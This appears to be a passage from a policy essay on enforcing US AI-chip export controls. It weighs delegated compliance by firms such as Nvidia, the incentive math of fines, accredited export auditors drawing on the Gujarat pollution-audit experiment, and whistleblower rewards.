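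The administration's request for fiscal year 2027 would bring BIS's budget to $450 million and its staff to 1,077 positions, the latter figure according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*. Enforcement would get $301 million and 669 positions. The bill described in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* would give the agency slightly less, $414.2 million. That would still be a large increase for an agency whose funding only roughly doubled from 2013 to 2024. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found that BIS had no long-term plan for how many people it needed.

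Few of these people work where smuggled chips go. Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) reported that BIS had 12 export control officers abroad. In July 2026, Kessler put the number of enforcement officials overseas at 25, possibly using a broader definition, and asked for 65. The Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America’s Technological Edge* describes a period when one officer covered all of South-East Asia and Australia, although the region is central to chip smuggling.

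A rough calculation shows what those officials would face if they had to follow the chips themselves. Voronoi puts Nvidia's shipments in the last quarter of 2025 at 2.96 million H100 equivalents, a measure that converts every chip into the number of Nvidia H100s with the same 8-bit speed. A Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5, so even if Nvidia had shipped nothing but Blackwells, it would have shipped about 1.2 million chips. Many of those stayed in the United States. Suppose that only a tenth went abroad:

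1,200,000 × 0.1 ÷ 25 = 4,800 chips per official per quarter,

or about 75 every working day. With 65 officials the number would fall to about 29 a day. The officials also have every other controlled product to deal with, and chips that they checked last year can move this year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated in January 2026 that the world's total stock of AI compute had passed 15 million H100 equivalents.

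The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difficulty because officials inspect buildings, and one large data centre can hold tens of thousands of chips. A government that inspected only the biggest sites could cover much of the compute, but it would miss the small shipments through resellers, which are the easiest to divert.

BIS's record on ordinary exports is not encouraging either. After a shipment, BIS officers sometimes visit the buyer to check that the goods are there and being used as promised. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counted 174 such checks for China and Hong Kong in fiscal year 2024, against 1,786,369 exports, or about one check per 10,300 exports. The figure covers all goods, most of them much less sensitive than AI chips, and BIS tries to choose the riskiest shipments. But the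 office's companion audit on Russia and Belarus found weaknesses in how BIS chose high-risk shipments.

The auditors found problems with the checks BIS did select. Of 642 checks for China and Hong Kong over five years, 99 were still open in its computer system, and officers had never carried out 23 of those. In 13 cases, staff failed to put Chinese parties with unsatisfactory results on a watch list. BIS's managers learned of the backlog from the auditors. One supervisor partly blamed the computer system, which cannot alert anyone to an overdue check, so officials have to open the files one by one.

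Supporters of delegation conclude from these numbers that the realistic alternative to enforcement by firms is very little enforcement. I think they are largely right, but the audit also creates a problem for them. They give the state credit because it supervises the firms, and an agency that lost track of 99 of its own checks may not be supervising them very closely. In a related finding on controlled technology and software, the inspector general reported that BIS had no programme for assessing whether companies' internal controls worked, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says*. More money could help with both problems. BIS has accepted the recommendations on its China checks, and in *When Oversight Findings Lead to More Oversight*, Salehi (2026) draws on her experience as a former inspector general and expects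 agencies in this position to scrutinise companies more closely.

### Other promises that states keep through companies

Supporters can also point out that governments delegate much of their enforcement without anyone concluding that their promises are empty. *The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo 2020) describes how American regulators require large companies to police other businesses. BP must audit the operators of offshore oil platforms for environmental compliance, Pfizer must ensure its suppliers follow health and safety rules, and American Express must watch its debt collectors for deceptive practices. Businesses were also crucial to the introduction of the personal income tax. Heim and colleagues add that some governments require telephone and internet companies to retain customer data, and that banks screen their customers under international standards. The bank standards are especially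 relevant because governments coordinate them, so each government relies partly on screening by other countries' banks.

If delegation alone discredited a pledge, it would discredit most of these too. Critics of the chip controls therefore need a more specific objection, for example that the firms are unsuitable or that nobody is monitoring them.

Van Loo also explains why a large company may be a stronger enforcer than a hired auditor. An auditor's client can take its business elsewhere if it dislikes the result. When BP audits a platform operator, BP is the customer, and the operator may not survive losing BP's business. Nvidia's buyers pay it, as an auditor's clients do, but they have few other suppliers, which gives Nvidia some of the power that BP has over its contractors.

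Microsoft described its agreement with G42 as a source of assurances to the American and Emirati governments, which implies that the company helps the two governments rely on each other. Microsoft had an obvious interest in saying so, but the export licences it needs give the US government a way to hold it to that claim.

The precedents also include failures. Van Loo begins with Mark Zuckerberg's appearance before the Senate in 2018, after Facebook had failed to stop the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica from accessing millions of users' accounts. The Federal Trade Commission then sought its largest fine ever. A supporter of delegation would say that the state was still keeping its promise when it pursued the firm that had failed to do its part, though the affected users might reasonably have wanted more. Van Loo does not endorse the model, which he considers too new for strong conclusions,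 and he warns that bad design could give companies a great deal of unaccountable power.

### Developers with their own data centres

The four-role scheme assumes that the cloud provider and the AI developer are different companies, but some leading developers own their data centres or have exclusive partnerships with the companies that do. Heim and colleagues reply that the duties should also cover internal use, so that a company could not avoid them by saying it had no customers. That closes a legal loophole, but the developer would still be keeping records on itself and deciding whether to cut itself off.

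How much this gap matters depends on what the state has promised. If it has promised that developers will report their largest training runs, the gap is serious, because the companies most likely to do such runs have no outside provider. The gap matters less if the promise is to keep advanced chips from Chinese companies. A Chinese developer that wants its own data centre in Malaysia still has to buy the chips, and the headquarters test applies to that sale. The seller can't control how the developer uses the chips afterwards, but this promise doesn't require it to.

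### Customers who move elsewhere

A customer that one provider refuses can also go to a provider outside the scheme. Heim and colleagues regard this as a serious problem and say their proposal depends on many countries adopting it. They also worry that strict American rules could make American providers less competitive abroad and so send more customers to providers that do not check. A customer could instead split its work among several providers so that none of them sees a large job. Heim and colleagues propose common reporting standards that would let someone add the pieces together.

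For export controls, a further reply is that providers outside the scheme also need chips. Under the November 2026 rule, a foreign operator that rents too much compute to Chinese companies without a licence risks losing access to later chips. This threat is strongest against operators that plan to grow. It is weaker against those that already have all the chips they want, and has little effect on those that can manage with Huawei's. It also weakens as Chinese chips improve, because it depends on the American designers' market share, which the firms' willingness to screen customers does nothing to preserve.

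## The case against counting delegated compliance

Critics of delegation doubt that liability can outweigh the money a firm earns from a doubtful customer. Their argument has three premises:

- The firm profits from the sale.
- The firm itself judges whether the sale is suspicious.
- The government can punish the firm for a later diversion only if the firm knew, or had reason to know, that diversion was likely.

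The firm therefore does better by not finding out. Critics conclude from this that the state has not kept its promise, which assumes, usually without saying so, that a state has not kept its word if the people doing the work are better off doing it badly. A border guard who received a share of the value of everything he let through might be perfectly honest, but no foreign government would accept his logbook as proof that the border was closed.

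Both leaders of the Senate Banking Committee made a political version of this argument when they questioned Jensen Huang on 3 December 2026. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, said the core issue was trust and asked whether "supposedly American companies" could hold the country's most sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, accused Huang of spending years raising Nvidia's profits at the expense of national security, and asked why the government had let him. She also said he had repeatedly lied, including about smuggling (Office of Sen. Elizabeth Warren, *Warren Opening Statement at Jensen Huang Hearing*, 2026).

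Warren's accusation of lying is separate from the argument about incentives. If Huang lied about diversions, he knew of them, and Nvidia should be liable under the knowledge standard. The argument about incentives would apply even if everything Huang said was true. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he believed that the company had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer it thought was sending them on to China, or would do so. That statement could be true however many chips reached China, as long as Nvidia believed its customers. The statement is also narrower than the legal test, under which awareness of a high probability is enough. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that he conceded that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China but maintained that the company had complied with the rules, and both statements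 could be true.

Two House chairmen, Brian Mast and John Moolenaar, had questioned Huang under oath two days earlier and accused him of "willful blindness" to his role in national security. They counted 138 uses of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know", according to IANS's *Republican House chairmen release Nvidia chief Huang's interview transcript* (2026). "Willful blindness" resembles the knowledge standard, but the chairmen used it to describe a general attitude. Huang's failure to remember in December is weak evidence that Nvidia avoided asking questions when it made a sale.

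### When it pays to refuse

A simple model shows how large the incentive might be. Suppose a firm receives a doubtful order on which it would make a profit of *m*. The chance that the buyer will divert the chips is *q*. If that happens, *p* is the chance that the government proves the firm liable and *F* is the fine. *R* stands for the other losses the firm can expect after a diversion, such as lost licences or customers. A firm that cares only about money refuses the sale when

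q(pF + R) > m.

The law limits *F*. *§ 4819. Penalties* of the U.S. Code caps the civil fine for each violation at $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. An inflation adjustment raised the fixed amount to $374,474 in January 2025 (CM Trade Law, 2025), and that figure still applies because the White House budget office cancelled the 2026 adjustment (Baker McKenzie, 2026). For sales above about $187,000, the limit is therefore twice the value of the sale. BIS sometimes imposes the maximum, as it did when Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million in February 2026 (Mondaq, 2026). The unlawful sales in that case were therefore worth about $126 million.

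Take a sale of $1 billion with a profit of $700 million. A 70% margin is close to the gross margin Nvidia has reported in recent years. The maximum fine is $2 billion. If there are no other losses and the buyer is certain to divert the chips, the firm refuses only when

p × $2,000 million > $700 million, so p > 0.35.

A firm that was sure its buyer was a smuggler would still expect to make money unless the government could prove the firm's liability more than about one time in three. To prove that, investigators would have to find the chips and then evidence of what the firm knew.

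Now suppose that the chance of diversion is 0.3. The condition becomes

0.3 × p × $2,000 million > $700 million, so p > 1.17.

No fine within the current limit is large enough to make the sale unprofitable. Even if BIS detected every diversion and won every case, the firm would pay $600 million in fines on a sale that earned it $700 million.

The firm's decision depends on its profit margin, not the size of the sale, because the maximum fine grows with the sale. If the firm faces no other losses, it refuses when *q* times *p* is more than half its margin. That threshold is 0.35 for the chip designer, but only 0.05 for a server builder that earns 10% on the same order. The fine therefore has the least effect on the chip designer, which has the most control over supply.

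### What it is worth not to know

It would be harsh to expect a seller to turn away every buyer with a 30% chance of being a smuggler, since 70% of them are honest. The rules ask the seller to inquire first. Suppose that an inquiry costs *c* and always reveals the truth. A firm that inquires keeps the profit from honest buyers and turns away the others, so on average it earns (1 − q)m − c. A firm that sells without looking earns m − q(pF + R). Inquiring is more profitable when

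pF + R > m + c/q.

If the inquiry costs $1 million and there are no other losses, *p* has to be above 0.352, almost the same as the 0.35 needed when diversion was certain. A fine can therefore give a firm enough reason to investigate a buyer even when it doesn't give enough reason to refuse that buyer outright. The possible loss of the $700 million sale deters the firm from investigating, while the cost of the inquiry hardly matters.

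If the chance of proving liability against a firm that did not look is only 0.1, selling without looking brings in an average of 700 − 0.3 × 200 = $640 million. Looking first brings in an average of 0.7 × 700 − 1 = $489 million. The firm therefore makes $151 million more on average by not looking, which illustrates the critics' conclusion that ignorance is profitable.

Nobody knows the value of *p*, and 0.1 is only an illustration. Peters (2026), who runs enforcement at BIS, gave Congress some reason to think it is low. He testified that violators exploit the agency's small staff by diverting more goods and hiding behind more complex international networks. He also said the financial penalties were "not enough to punish and deter bad actors", and compared BIS's fixed limit with the limit of about $1.2 million for illegal arms exports. This comparison isn't relevant to large sales, because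 the arms rules also allow a fine of twice the transaction's value.

A bill from Representative Keith Self would make a bigger difference. It would raise the limit to $1.2 million or four times the value of the transaction, according to his office's *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement of U.S. Export Control* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 44 to 0 in April 2026, according to wtfvote.us's bill-tracking page, *To amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018* (2025). A Senate version has been with Scott's own committee since June.

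### Losses beyond the fine

Besides fining a company, the government can revoke its export licences or ban it from exporting controlled goods, even without a criminal case. A person who wilfully breaks the rules can go to prison for up to 20 years. The criminal fine is at most $1 million, but a convicted company also forfeits the full sale price and may lose its right to export for up to ten years.

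The table applies some of these changes to the $1 billion sale, one at a time, and shows how high the chance of proven liability must be in each case before the firm refuses.

| Change to the example | If diversion is certain | If the chance of diversion is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.35 | No chance is high enough |
| Maximum fine of four times the sale | 0.175 | 0.58 |
| Forfeiture of the $1 billion price as well as the fine | 0.23 | 0.78 |
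| Other losses of $2 billion after any diversion | Firm refuses anyway | 0.17 |
| Profit of $100 million (a 10% margin) | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Profit of $50 million | 0.025 | 0.083 |

An export ban could change the result most. With a 0.3 chance of diversion and a 0.1 chance of proven liability, other losses have to exceed about $2.1 billion before the firm refuses. If a one-year export ban would cost Nvidia $50 billion in profit, the firm would refuse if a diversion had a little over a 4% chance of leading to one. This supports the firms' reply that a company with one dominant regulator has too much to lose to take chances with that regulator.

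The reply works only if the company believes the threat, and the companies with the most to lose from a ban are the least likely to face one. US officials would be reluctant to ban Nvidia because that would cut off allied governments and the foreign data centres of American cloud companies, along with any smugglers. A ban on a small reseller is more believable, but the reseller has less to lose, and its owners may be able to start again under another name.

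The threat of prison is useful because it applies to individuals, whereas the model treats the firm as a single person. A sales manager might receive a bonus but not the $700 million, and few bonuses would justify risking 20 years in prison. However, the threat covers only wilful violations, so it does more to deter people who already know about a diversion than to make anyone look for one.

Bad publicity seems to have had some effect on Nvidia. Huang told the Senate that the company had created two posts, chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and that its board had set up a committee on national security and export controls. He said that until recently he had not seen Nvidia's place in geopolitics clearly enough. But the administration also supported him. According to Mollman and Feldman, Huang disclosed that President Trump telephoned him twice while he was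 briefly out of his post as chief executive, and that Vice President Vance offered to have officials reassure the board about his return. Huang blamed the turmoil at Nvidia on his extramarital affairs, not on any sale, so the episode is an imperfect test. Still, other executives may have concluded that a company the White House likes will suffer less than *R* suggests.

### The government's share of the sales

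The US government has its own financial interest in chip sales to China. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay it 15% of their revenue from certain sales there, including sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip less powerful than the H200. Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, later told lawmakers he had informed the administration that the company would not pay, because he saw no legal basis for the charge (News Made Clear's *Nvidia lawyer told Congress company would not pay 15% of H20 sales* (2026), reporting a story by MS NOW).

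The 25% charge on H200 sales came out of a personal negotiation. Huang testified that Trump first asked for 50%, that Huang suggested 15%, and that Trump decided on 25%, which Huang accepted (Cameron, 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*). By November 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 580,000 H200s to Chinese companies. If each sold for $25,000, the government's share would be about $3.6 billion, roughly 15 times BIS's 2026 budget. The government can have received very little of that money, because few of the chips have been sold.

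The charge gives officials a reason to permit more sales, but less reason to overlook smuggling, since the Treasury earns nothing from a smuggled chip. It therefore weakens the limit more than it weakens enforcement. A state that allows H200 exports for a fee and blocks all more powerful chips is keeping its current promise, though that promise is weaker than the one it made in 2022.

The charge may also give the seller a perverse incentive. Nvidia would owe the government $250 million on a licensed $1 billion sale to China, but nothing on a sale of the same size to a Malaysian company that later moved the chips to Shenzhen. Unless Nvidia can pass the charge on to its Chinese customers, the Malaysian sale is now more profitable than the licensed one.

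A government shareholding would create a more direct conflict, because the government would lose money whenever it fined the company or restricted its exports. Trump told the *New York Post* in December that he had thought about taking a stake in Nvidia, according to Cameron. Warren said some officials already had this problem. She said the president apparently owns tens of millions of dollars of Nvidia stock, and the family company of Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary who oversees BIS, evidently holds some too.

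BIS approved more than 879,000 of the 3.4 million AI chips that companies asked to sell to China, or about 26%, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). That record does not suggest that BIS approves whatever brings in money. But the approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) designates as Chinese military companies. In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (2026), Scissors and Wong accuse Washington of knowingly protecting loopholes that China can exploit. At least for Alibaba and Tencent, nobody had to deceive BIS about the buyer. Critics who want officials rather than companies to make these decisions have to explain why officials would decide better.

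### Lobbying over the rules

Huang told the Senate that the government sets policy and that Nvidia's responsibility is to comply. But he negotiated one of the terms himself, and Warren said he lobbied successfully against provisions in last year's defence bill that would have restricted chip sales to China. She also listed $1 million he gave to Trump's inauguration, another $1 million to dine with the president, and Nvidia's pledge of $25 million towards a White House ballroom. She suggested that these might explain the administration's leniency, but did not prove it.

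Lobbying does not necessarily make a company less compliant, because a firm that expects to get a rule changed has less reason to break it. But it harms the people relying on the promise, who cannot tell how long the limit will last. A company that has argued for years that a limit is pointless may also interpret its unclear parts in its own favor. The November 2026 rule leaves much open to interpretation, including what counts as robust due diligence.

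Nvidia does not always get its way. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on the day of the hearing, Scott agreed to attach three export-control bills to this year's defence bill. One of them would stop Nvidia from selling Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

### How well the premises hold up

China's limited share of current sales, which defenders of the firms cite, does not answer the critics, because diverted chips appear in a company's accounts as sales to Singapore or Malaysia. BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026) attributes the small number of H200 sales to controls by both Washington and Beijing. China also remains a large potential market. Huang told the House that the market Nvidia had left behind was worth about $100 billion a year.

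A shortage of chips would be a better answer. If Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, refusing a suspect buyer costs it only the difference between that buyer's price and the next buyer's. On a $1 billion order, a 5% difference would be $50 million, and the last row of the table shows how much easier it is to deter the firm when that is all it would lose. The premise that the firm profits from the sale is therefore weak while chips are scarce, but it becomes stronger when supply catches up or when smugglers pay well above the normal price.

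The premise that the firm judges its own sales is mostly true. A seller that decides it needs no licence usually tells officials nothing. Defenders reply that the government sets the limits, and sets them in detail for H200s going to China, but BIS still relies on the exporter to certify that it has met them.

Critics overstate the third premise when they shorten it to "punished only if it knew". Michael Huneke, a trade lawyer, argues in Bloomberg Law's *Export Controls ‘Loopholes’ Are a Risky Path for Trade Compliance* (2024) that the broad definition of knowledge exists to defeat plausible deniability. US authorities have used the same definition in foreign bribery cases to punish companies that ignored a risk without being certain of the crime. Companies that apply for licences face a stricter duty. The law treats what they tell the Commerce Department as a continuing statement, and they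 must correct it once they receive information that would alert "a reasonably prudent person" to a change, however trusting they are themselves.

But the company has to receive the information first. Huneke also notes that export controls have to rely on what buyers report about themselves, and that smugglers have set up a fake company with its own website and labelled shipments as tea or toys. The government can punish a seller that ignored warning signs, but it will struggle to punish one that asked only questions these smugglers could easily answer.

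Sellers can therefore still profit from not knowing where their chips go in some sales, mainly those in which the paperwork looks good, chips are plentiful and the seller does not expect to lose its right to export. This makes a company's own report of its compliance poor evidence that a state has kept its word. The compliance may still have value, because the incentive to remain ignorant depends heavily on *p*. If someone other than the seller regularly checked where the chips were, a seller that chose not to look could no longer assume that nobody would find out.

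## The view that only independently checked compliance counts

People who hold the third view would give a state credit only for compliance confirmed by someone with no stake in the sale. They need not think that Nvidia or Microsoft is dishonest. Even if a company turns away every smuggler it meets and the state is keeping its promise, nobody can tell this from the company's own report, because a careless company would write much the same one.

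US rules already require an independent laboratory to test the H200 chips bound for China, but only to confirm how powerful they are. Several proposals would have outsiders check where chips went and how carefully firms screened their customers.

### Accredited export auditors

*Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* summarises a proposal that Grunewald developed with Onni Aarne, a fellow researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. BIS would require importers of certain goods, including AI chips, to hire a BIS-accredited auditing firm, and would approve each firm's audit plan. The auditor would visit data centres at random, check that the number of servers matched expectations, inspect a few of them more closely and report any evidence of a violation to BIS. The auditors could be big accounting firms, inspection companies such as SGS and Bureau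 Veritas, new specialist firms or manufacturers, though a manufacturer that had sold the chips would not be independent.

BIS could make an audit a condition of a licence, or it could waive the licence requirement for sales to importers that hire an approved auditor. A waiver would spare the exporter an application, but officials could not refuse the sale in advance, and an auditor might discover a diversion months after the chips had reached China.

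Grunewald estimates that 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a random chip within six months, if auditors visit larger sites more often. That figure is an average over chips, and it can conceal large differences between sites. Suppose that auditors choose sites with a probability proportional to the number of chips there, and that a visit always exposes a diversion. They make 420 visits in six months. For a site that should hold 10,000 of the million chips, the chance of at least one visit is

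1 − 0.99⁴²⁰ ≈ 0.985.

For a site that should hold 500 chips, it is

1 − 0.9995⁴²⁰ ≈ 0.19.

A smuggler would therefore do better with many small front companies than with one large one. In the earlier model, a fine gave a chip designer with a 70% margin enough reason to investigate a buyer only if the chance of proven liability exceeded about 0.35. Audits on this pattern could not raise the chance to that level for sales to 500-chip sites, so auditors would have to visit small sites more often than their size suggests.

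BIS could penalise an auditor that failed to carry out its approved plan, but it is less clear what would happen to one that made every planned visit and still missed a thousand smuggled chips. That auditor would apparently have met its obligations, and its client would have no reason to complain. Making auditors pay for every diversion they missed would give them a stronger reason to search thoroughly, but they might then refuse to work for the riskiest importers, which most need auditing.

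### Auditing customer screening and rented compute

An inspection can show that the chips are in the building, but not whether the seller screened the buyer properly or who is using the chips remotely. Avellar and Grunewald describe one audit for the seller's screening and another for remote use.

The audit of customer screening starts when a customer crosses a threshold, such as buying a certain number of restricted chips within 12 months. An accredited auditor, or an accredited software platform that analyses supply chains, prepares a report on the customer. The report covers the customer's owners and affiliates, where and for what purpose it will use the chips, whether it appears on any US government list, and how the seller resolved any red flags. The exporter uploads the report to a BIS system, which automatically compares it with licences and shipment records. If the records show that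 a customer has crossed the threshold but no report exists, the system alerts BIS staff. They also review every high-risk case and decide whether to act.

The automatic comparison matters because the exporter decides which customers need a report, and an exporter that wants to avoid scrutiny can leave a customer out. BIS would notice the omission if the exporter's own shipments to that customer totaled more than the threshold, but probably not if the customer had bought through three resellers under three names.

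The second audit measures how much compute a cloud provider has supplied to each customer. The provider first collects its billing records and the logs showing which chips it allocated to whom. It then calculates each customer's use:

compute = peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds of use × number of chips.

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the customer achieved. A provider that cannot measure it can assume a standard value or estimate it from electricity use. The provider then adds up each customer's jobs, checks the total against the hours it billed, and reports to BIS or an accredited auditor twice a year.

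The provider carries out all these steps itself, so the procedure is closer to a tax return than to an audit. It becomes independent only if the auditor checks the underlying logs. The auditor would also need the allocation logs to tell whether a provider had exceeded the threshold in the November 2026 rule. That threshold applies to the computing power available at one time, whereas Avellar and Grunewald's formula, which predates the rule, measures the total work done, so the six-monthly totals would not be enough.

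Avellar and Grunewald rate each kind of check on how reliably it would detect a violation and how much access it needs.

| Check | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | High | Invasive | Established |
| Audit of customer screening | Medium | Not invasive | Relatively established |
| Audit of compute supplied | Medium | Relatively invasive | Novel |

A high rating means even a well-funded buyer with links to a state would find the check difficult to evade. A medium rating means the check provides meaningful assurance, but a sophisticated buyer could evade it. The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and nobody has tested them in the field.

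The screening audit is rated "not invasive", which is hard to reconcile with its purpose. A check with that rating relies on information that is public or that the company already reports. But Avellar and Grunewald also want the audit to confirm that companies have not deliberately avoided learning about their customers. A company that had told its sales staff not to ask questions would be unlikely to report it. To find out, an auditor would have to read internal messages or interview the staff, which is much more intrusive.

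### When the client pays the auditor

An importer that hires its own auditor can also replace it. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from a two-year experiment on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the state pollution regulator and reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat had required certain highly polluting plants to hire private auditors to measure their emissions in three seasons each year and report to the regulator. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and auditors caught filing inaccurate reports could lose their certification. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper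 audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 to carry out. Many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

The experiment covered two industrial regions and included all 473 plants there that had to have these audits. Duflo and colleagues randomly placed 233 under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. Under the new rules, they assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, so the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

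Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. The new rules reduced false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditing firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not come merely from choosing better firms.

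About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants had made the largest cuts. They had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. Without those penalties, better audits might have made the records more accurate but not reduced pollution.

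Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. They argue that the parts depend on each other. If plants could still choose their auditors, for example, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with some repeat visits. The new rules also did not significantly increase the number of plants that submitted audits. Roughly three in ten plants in each group submitted none, which is a concern for any scheme that relies on exporters to identify which customers need auditing.

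Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, found a similar effect of payment in a larger, observational sample. They analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at nearly 6,000 suppliers worldwide. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the company buying its goods did. They also reported fewer when a member of the team had audited the same supplier before, when the team had less experience or training, and when all its members were men. Without repeat visits to check the auditors' reports, it is hard to know how many violations they missed, and suppliers that pay for their own audits may differ from others in other ways. Still, the finding about returning auditors suggests that an auditor can become less independent over time even if the same party keeps paying.

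The export auditors that Aarne and Grunewald propose would start in much the same position as Gujarat's auditors before the experiment. BIS would accredit them and could punish them, but the importer would hire them. An importer that planned to divert chips would look for a lenient auditor. BIS's power to approve audit plans would limit how far auditors could compete by promising to do less. But Gujarat had also prescribed what auditors should measure and how they should report it, and many reported false readings anyway.

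BIS could copy the rest of the Gujarat reform by collecting fees from importers, assigning auditors at random and having its own officials repeat one visit in five. At 70 inspections a month for every million chips, that would mean 168 repeat visits a year. BIS makes about 1,500 checks a year on exports of all kinds, so this would be a substantial but manageable addition. Random assignment would remove some of the price competition that Aarne and Grunewald expect to make auditing cheaper, although auditors could compete for more assignments by being accurate.

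The Gujarat results probably apply better to counting chips than to judging customers. If a second inspector finds 400 chips where the first reported 500, someone made a mistake or moved the chips. But two honest auditors can disagree about whether a shareholder in Singapore is acting for a company in Shenzhen, so paying them for accuracy would be harder.

### The auditors promised in the White House accord

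Nvidia has already agreed to hire an outside auditor, but for a different purpose. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its main commitments. Each company is to monitor its AI models' capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure the models do not break into other systems. An internal team is to check that these controls work, an "independent external auditor or evaluator" is to assess them separately, and an independent board committee is to receive the reports.

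The quoted commitments concern the companies' own models and do not mention export controls, customer screening or the location of chips. Under the accord, Nvidia is only a target, not an intermediary. Even if an auditor gave Nvidia a perfect report, the public would know no more about where its chips had gone.

The accord is also a weak model for export audits. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the companies agreed to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore be hired a month before the standards exist, and the accord sets no date for them to finish. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to do assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest.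 Desai's company sells such assessments and would probably benefit from stricter requirements. But an auditor that depends on its client for future work has the same conflict of interest as the auditors in Gujarat.

The companies to be audited also helped shape the terms. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, reports that Meta's chief executive began thinking about what became the accord at a state dinner the week before. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, reports that Microsoft and Amazon, two of the largest cloud providers, attended the signing but did not sign. Even if the signatories later added export compliance to the audits, the accord would not cover how either company screens its cloud customers.

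### Rewards for whistleblowers

An auditor can find that chips are missing, but a seller's liability usually depends on what it knew when it sold them, and its own employees are best placed to provide proof of that. Even if audits detected 95% of diversions, investigators would have to prove the seller's knowledge in about 37% of the detected cases to reach the 0.35 in the earlier model.

In *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls*, Grunewald (2025) supports the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in April 2025. The bill would give people who report violations to BIS between 10% and 30% of any resulting penalty, keep their identities confidential and protect them from retaliation. Fines would pay for the programme. In the earlier example of a $1 billion sale, the maximum fine is $2 billion, so a whistleblower could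 receive between $200 million and $600 million, more than almost any sales bonus.

The bill follows a programme at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, which had awarded whistleblowers more than $2.2 billion by mid-2025. In one case, three whistleblowers shared $83 million after the brokerage Merrill Lynch paid $415 million for misusing customers' funds. Grunewald says researchers have not studied the programme's effect on lawbreaking enough, but that existing work suggests it has reduced fraud in financial reports and deterred insider trading.

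TechInsights, an outside research firm, received no reward for discovering that a Huawei AI chip appeared to come from TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes most advanced chips. TechInsights told TSMC, which reported the problem to US authorities, but by then millions of chips had gone to China. Grunewald calculates that an employee who had reported the problem when TSMC had made only half of those chips could have earned more than $150 million under the bill.

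Large rewards may also attract false or exaggerated reports. The SEC requires whistleblowers to swear that their information is true and bans people who file frivolous reports. Smuggling through small foreign resellers is a harder problem, as IAPS's *Issue Brief* on the bill also recognises. BIS may be unable to collect a fine from a company in Malaysia with no American assets, and a whistleblower promised a share of that fine would then receive nothing. The rewards would work best at companies with a large presence in the United States, where BIS can collect.

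A whistleblower programme gives weaker evidence than an audit that a state is keeping its promise. An inspector can count the chips and confirm that none are missing, but if no whistleblower comes forward, there may have been no violation, or the people who knew about one may have been well paid to keep quiet.

### Cost, trade secrets and deception

Companies could object that audits would make chips more expensive. Grunewald estimates the cost at $2.5 million a year for every million chips, which is about 0.005% of their purchase price, or roughly $3,000 for each of the 840 annual visits. That seems low for sending a specialist to a data centre abroad. Avellar and Grunewald themselves describe on-site inspections as labour-intensive and costly, and recommend them mainly for high-risk exports.

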